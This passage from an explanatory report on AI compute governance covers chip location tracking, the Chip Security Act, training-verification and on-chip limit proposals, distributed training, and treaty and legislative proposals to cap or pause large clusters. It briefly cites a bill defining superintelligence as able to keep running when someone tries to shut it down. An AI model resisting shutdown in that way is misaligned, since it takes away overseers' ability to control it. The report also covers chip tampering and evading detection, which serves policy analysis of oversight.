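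Nvidia first required the software for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners, which gives them preferred access to chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* noted that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer. The company extended the requirement to all foreign neoclouds on 30 November 2026 and says it will use the software to verify chips during BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

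This is a useful step, but it leaves large gaps. The requirement covers neoclouds, but a smuggler may be a distributor or a shell company that never runs the chips. A check during an audit also doesn't cover the months between audits. BIS would learn more if chips reported to a landmark at random times and the results went directly to the agency.

The Chip Security Act, which Congress may soon pass as part of the annual defence bill, would create a legal duty to secure chips sent abroad. The version introduced in May 2025 would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026 would allow a year and also permit methods other than location verification.

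That version would require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted a chip. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, but only from techniques that were feasible on the day the act became law. That limit probably rules out any method that needs a new chip design.

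The choice of verification method will decide how much the law achieves. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) lists inspections, sworn company statements and location signals among the options. It reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, found location signals the cheapest. They are also the hardest to evade, while sworn statements would add little to what customers already promise. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by an author without legal training, rightly argues that audits should be random or at very short notice rather than "periodic", because owners who know when an inspector is coming have time to prepare.

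CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* finds that a draft of the bill also did not explain how officials would verify a chip's location if someone had compromised its secure hardware, or what penalty a user would face for faking the signal. The draft left stronger measures, such as slowing a chip down, to a later study. The act would therefore help officials find a diverted chip but not disable it. Foster plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027 under which advanced chips would need a valid licence to operate.

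Opponents worry that foreign customers will distrust chips that report their location. Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about the security of its chips after the bill appeared, and the company replied that they contained no "kill switches" or back doors. Delay-based checks don't need such features and reveal only a rough location. But a buyer in Jakarta or Riyadh may prefer a supplier that the US Congress can't instruct, which would help Huawei if it had enough chips to sell.

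### Checking what the chips are doing

An auditor could use cloud companies' billing and usage records to check whether a customer received more computing power than the rules allow. Ansari classes such records as "currently deployable", and Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of audits based on them as medium. The records' main weaknesses are that they are split between providers and don't cover companies that run their own chips.

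Usage patterns can also indicate the type of work. As mentioned earlier, software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in tests on ten types of model. But when large training runs are rare, even software this accurate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a cloud company handles 1,000 big jobs, of which 10 are training runs that it has to report. If the software is right 95% of the time for both kinds of job, it will flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 50 other jobs, so about five out of six flags would be false alarms. Officials could still use the flags to decide where to ask questions, but a flag would not be enough for a penalty.

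A developer could instead prove what it has done. In a "proof of training", the developer regularly saves a copy of the model's weights, along with a record of the data used since the last copy. An inspector picks a few intervals at random, repeats the training and compares the results. Rerunning 10 intervals out of 1,000 would take 1% of the original compute. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that is 10^24 FLOP, or about three days' work for 10,000 H100s. The developer would also have to trust the inspector's cluster with its weights and data, so one proposal is to use a neutral cluster that both sides trust.

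Such a proof covers only the training run that the developer declares. To show that it did nothing else, the developer would have to account for all the time on its chips, including the time spent on failed experiments and customers' jobs.

The chips could help with this accounting. The H100 has a "trusted execution environment", an isolated area whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or change. In principle, it could confirm, without revealing the model or the data, that a certain program ran. According to Ansari, this worked for only one GPU at a time, though Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would support larger groups. A frontier training run uses tens of thousands of GPUs. Ansari judges that both this method and proof of training still need research and development.

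### Limits built into the chip

A meter on the chip could count its operations, which would give regulators the training-compute figure they now rely on developers for. The H100 already has counters of this kind, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and they are not secure against tampering by the chip's owner.

The researcher James Petrie has proposed placing thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each would hold an allowance that runs down as the chip works, and the chip would stop functioning properly unless an authority renewed the allowance. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of those in an H100. Ansari suspects that the blocks would need to be larger to resist attack. In a milder version, a chip without a valid licence would drop to 1% of its normal speed.

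Other limits would affect only some kinds of work. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) simulates an Nvidia A100 modified to restrict access to its own memory. In one test, reducing a shared on-chip memory to an eighth of its normal size cut the speed of processing a prompt by up to 80% but hardly affected the speed of writing an answer. Making the same memory eight times slower to respond slowed the writing of an answer but hardly affected prompt processing. The extra circuits would be small, but nobody has built the chip.

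Another idea is to slow the connections between chips so that nobody can combine too many chips. A group of chips might communicate at full speed internally but at less than 1 gigabyte per second with chips outside the group, compared with 900 gigabytes per second for NVLink on the H100. Ansari calls the idea speculative. No such chip exists, and no published analysis has established what speed limit would stop frontier training without harming ordinary scientific computing.

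Anyone who has a chip can try to tamper with it. Ansari expects ordinary companies to mainly attack the software, and existing protections can resist such attacks fairly well. A government laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but doing so for thousands would be impractical. Ansari therefore argues that protection only has to make cheating expensive and leave evidence for inspectors, as the IAEA's seals do. A flaw that a government planted at the factory would be more dangerous because it would affect every chip.

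The table compares Ansari's ratings of readiness with Avellar and Grunewald's ratings of effectiveness. "Near-term" means a method needs engineering work but no basic research. Avellar and Grunewald considered only methods that officials could introduce within about a year, so most of the on-chip proposals are missing from their list.

| Method | Readiness (Ansari) | Effectiveness (Avellar and Grunewald) |
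|---|---|---|
| Power monitoring | Deployable for rough detection | Not rated |
| Tracing export documents | Not rated | Low |
| Chip register | Near-term | Not rated |
| On-site inspection | Deployable | High |
| Video inspection | Not rated | Medium |
| Delay-based location check | Near-term in software | High |
| Cloud records | Deployable | Medium, if audited |
| Workload classification | Deployable if users cooperate | Not rated |
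| Proof of training | Needs research | Not rated |
| On-chip operation counter | Needs research | Not rated |
| On-chip off-switch | Needs research | Not rated |
| On-chip network limit | Speculative | Not rated |

As Avellar and Grunewald suggest, officials could locate chips by combining the methods rated as ready. They would run delay-based checks all the time, request video when a chip fails to respond, and visit the site if the video looks suspicious. No comparable set of methods exists for checking what an uncooperative developer does with its chips.

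### Training across distant sites

Most of these methods work best when a training run takes place at one large site, but newer training techniques let copies of a model at different sites train independently for many steps before they exchange updates.

According to Ansari, start-ups have used such methods to train models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. The computers training one of these models, INTELLECT-1, exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. At two bytes per parameter, a full set of corrections for 10 billion parameters is 20 gigabytes. Sending it every 38 minutes requires an average of about 70 megabits per second, which a good home connection can provide. Sending it every 10 seconds would require 16 gigabits per second.

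These models are tiny by the standards of 2026. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 42,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $84,000, not counting any efficiency lost to the slow connections. xAI's Grok 4 took an estimated 8,000 times as much compute.

It is unclear whether the methods would work as well at that scale. The connection may not be the main obstacle, because a trillion-parameter model would need about 7 gigabits per second on the same schedule, which a data centre can easily supply. But each site would need enough chips to hold the whole model, and the model may learn less from the same amount of computing if sites work alone for longer. Ansari gives no figures for that loss, so the amount of computing a distributed frontier run would need remains a guess.

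If distributed training methods do scale, satellites and power records will become less useful. A cluster of 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, but ten sites of 10,000 would each be near the limit of reliable detection, and a hundred sites of 1,000 would look like ordinary commercial buildings. Cloud companies would have to share their records to recognise that several jobs belonged to one training run. Limits on the connections between chips would also be much less useful, since they rely on training needing fast links.

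Ansari warns that frontier training could become less physically visible within a decade. Distributed training doesn't make the chips harder to count, however. A hundred small sites still need 100,000 chips from the same few factories, so a register that tracked chips from the factory onward would list them all. A delay-based check would also work as well for a chip in a small building as for one at Abilene.

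## Proposals to cap or pause large clusters

The training-compute laws in the European Union and the American states let a company train a model of any size if it meets certain requirements. Some researchers and politicians want upper limits instead. Their proposals limit different things, though people often group them together as calls for a "pause".

| Limit on | Quantity capped | Authority | Trigger |
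|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | Total operations (FLOP) | International body or national regulator | A planned run above the limit |
| Chips in one place or with one owner | Operations per second, or H100e | International body or national regulator | A cluster or holding above the limit |
| Data-centre construction | Power, water or land | Voters, local governments, grid operators | An application to build or connect |

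A company under a training limit could still own a million chips and use them to serve customers, and one with few chips could still train a large model by running them for longer. A town's refusal to host a data centre would not prevent either of these.

### Limits on a training run

One of the strictest proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop work towards AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. The United States and China would lead the treaty, which could last for decades.

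The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and a technical body could pause the run if it found something alarming. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds a limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, which is work such as reinforcement learning that improves a model after its main training run.

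These limits are far below the compute used to train frontier models. Grok 4 used an estimated 500 times the treaty's limit, and even DeepSeek's economical V3 used more than three times the limit. At $2 per H100-hour, 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million, so the ban would also affect start-ups and some universities. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and Scher and colleagues think that setting the limit too high would be worse than setting it too low.

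The treaty would still allow people to use existing models and to research narrow applications, such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. The technical body could also authorise specialised training runs for medical or safety purposes.

A council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty by unanimous decision. If the United States accused China of cheating, China could apparently veto an inspection, so the draft also relies on each country's own intelligence services. Penalties would start with sanctions, but members could attack a site that was developing superintelligence if other methods had failed. A country could leave after 12 months' notice.

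*New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a milder treaty, in which a compute threshold would trigger audits instead of a ban. A network of government AI safety institutes could then pause any project whose risks it judged unacceptable.

### Limits on hardware

MIRI's draft restricts where chips may be located but doesn't limit how many a company may own. Any cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) would have to move to a monitored facility. Colossus 2 could stay open and run existing models, provided inspectors could verify what its chips were doing.

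At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and five years to perform 10^24. The owner of a small unmonitored cluster could therefore evade the approval rule quite easily, but would need many more chips to break the ban in a reasonable time.

Two other proposals from 2025, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, would cap computing speed as well as training. The table uses thresholds collected by Koopmanschap and Barten, with H100 counts calculated at 16-bit precision.

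| Proposal | Training: approval or licence above | Training: ban above | Hardware: monitoring or licence above | Hardware: ban above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) |

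The last two proposals would allow training runs a thousand times larger than MIRI's, but Colossus 2 is still nearly 15 times the higher of their hardware limits. The hardware limit can also matter more than the training limit. At 40% utilisation, the largest cluster that *A Narrow Path* allows would need about eight years to perform 10^27 operations, and the largest that *Keep the Future Human* allows would need about 290 days.

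The effect of a hardware limit depends on whether regulators apply it to each site or to each owner. If it applied to each site, a company could own ten sites just below the limit and perhaps train one model across them. If a limit of 100,000 H100e applied to each owner, Google, which had around 5 million at the end of 2025, would have to give up or switch off about 98% of them. Many of those chips serve cloud customers.

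### Keeping the option of a cap

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments may later want to restrain AI but could by then have lost the ability to do so. Barnett, who also worked on MIRI's draft treaty, does not call for an immediate halt in the paper.

One of his main concerns is chips that nobody can find. Their number matters, even if they are a small share of the total. Suppose governments located 99% of the roughly 20 million H100e that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. If somebody brought the other 200,000 together, they could perform as many operations in about 73 days as Grok 4's training took in total.

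Barnett considers the spread of untracked chips difficult to reverse and the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. A few GPUs can run a finished model, so a government that waited until a dangerous model existed would have to control small clusters as well as large ones.

He recommends that governments track existing chips and require new ones to prove their location in order to work. Small buyers would mostly rent from cloud companies instead of buying chips. Governments would also keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections.

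Barnett admits that nobody knows how many dispersed chips would be too many. This uncertainty is a good reason to start with cheap measures such as tracking, but it also makes it hard to say how much a government should spend on more expensive ones. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against merely keeping the option open, because the evidence probably won't become much clearer before it is too late.

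### The 2026 calls for a slowdown

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The request doesn't name compute or any other means of control. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the letter asks for preparation, not an immediate slowdown.

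In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), proposing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and none of the three steps specifies a limit on compute.

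Amodei supports controls on chips and chipmaking equipment so that China cannot overtake the United States during a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". It proposes "speed limits" on AI systems that improve themselves, but compute is not among the five principles it lists for legislation.

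*How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project's response to the July letter, proposes limits on how developers use their compute. Its simplest option would make developers use all of their compute to serve outside customers, which would stop frontier training. Another would reserve at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research with published results, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Auditors inside the companies would check these percentages.

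OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e in December 2025 and split its compute that year about evenly between inference and research and development. Under the 70% and 25% rule, its compute for improving models would have fallen from about 870,000 H100e to 87,000. Because the rule limits only the share of compute, the remaining 5% would grow back to 870,000 H100e in about 20 months if OpenAI's total compute kept quadrupling each year. AI Futures Project would let the government adjust the shares as models became more capable, and the government would have to do so often.

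Congress has mostly considered other triggers. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal safety agency existed. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research and to keep running when someone tries to shut the system down. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's work if the work posed "an imminent catastrophic risk".

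President Trump has rejected a slowdown, the newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. Neither response suggests that a treaty between the two countries is close.

### Local limits on construction

Limits on data centres have more political support. American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them in November 2026. Local governments can refuse land, water or building permits, but they generally have no authority over what a company trains. A pause on grid approvals, such as the one in Texas, restricts access to electricity regardless of what the chips are used for.

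The main federal bills on data centres are also about resources. The No Harm Data Centers Act would make data centres pay the full cost of their energy and infrastructure. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which the Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance, would protect other electricity customers from the cost of supplying data centres. Both bills could make computing more expensive, but neither caps the amount of computing.

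Some politicians connect the two issues. William Lawrence, newly elected to the House from Michigan, campaigned mainly against local data centres and also called for a pause on AI development.

A local refusal can prevent pollution or protect a water supply, but its effect on total AI compute depends on what happens to the chips. A site like Abilene holds about a million H100e, or 5% of the world's total at the end of 2025. Refusing such a site would reduce total compute only if the chips stayed in storage. In 2026 the supply of chips was limited, so a company that could not build in one county had good reason to install its chips in another, or abroad.

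Local limits could have a larger effect if enough places adopted them, because sites would then become scarcer than chips and new clusters would open later. Developers could avoid a pause on new grid connections by generating their own electricity, as many already do, though they would still need permits for gas turbines.

Even a strict power limit doesn't cap a site's compute, because the owner could later install more efficient chips. A water limit is weaker still at a site with closed-loop cooling.

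### The arguments for and against caps

Supporters of a reserve option want governments to be able to stop AI development quickly in an emergency. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that opponents of restraint have no plan for a situation where humanity's survival depends on it. The American government already has much of what it would need to stop domestic development, because most of the country's AI compute is in large sites with known owners. AI Futures Project believes the government could slow American companies today with little preparation.

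Critics worry that officials would misuse the power to cap or pause large clusters. A compute limit that applies equally to every frontier developer reduces this danger because it is hard to use against one unpopular company. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, could target a single developer. It might also come too late, after someone had copied the model.

The most common objection is that development would move abroad. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that even company leaders who favour slowing down say no company can do it alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If China also paused but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, a developer in another country might catch up within a couple of years. Anthropic calls compute the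 most important ingredient of frontier models and says democracies have a substantial lead in it. A cap on American companies alone would shrink that lead.

AI Futures Project replies that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to imitate and fewer new methods to steal. This effect would end once they reached the American level, but the six-month estimate covers only the time needed to get there. Chinese companies had just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, so they might take much longer to move beyond the frontier than to reach it.

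Caps could also protect the companies that are already ahead. Under MIRI's treaty, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could keep selling models that no newcomer could legally train. Barnett's advice to steer small buyers towards cloud companies would strengthen the five companies that own most of the world's chips. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more, but this argument depends on superintelligence being near. A cap on each owner's chips would instead reduce the largest companies' holdings most, but it would also break up clusters that serve millions of customers.

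Efficiency gains would also weaken a fixed cap over time. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and below one after three to give the same protection. Governments would then be regulating single chips. Clusters of 16 H100s are already difficult to detect, because satellites reliably find only clusters of around 10,000 H100s or more. A hidden cluster of about that size could perform 10^24 operations in about three days.

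MIRI proposes restricting research into more efficient training, which Scher and colleagues admit is "normally a bad idea". They argue that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But governments would have to police ideas as well as hardware, and people can develop new training methods without a factory. Without this restriction, the compute limits would probably protect people for only a few years. Supporters of a short pause can accept that, because they need the limits to work only until safety research has caught up.

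The last major drawback is the loss of useful AI. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and a long ban on larger models might delay that. MIRI's exemptions would preserve existing models and specialised medical research, so the immediate loss would be small, but these would not replace future general models that might do better science. Scher and colleagues accept this loss because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction too high. Amodei thinks that developers can make the risk very small without stopping, and that an extra year or two for safety research would help a great deal.
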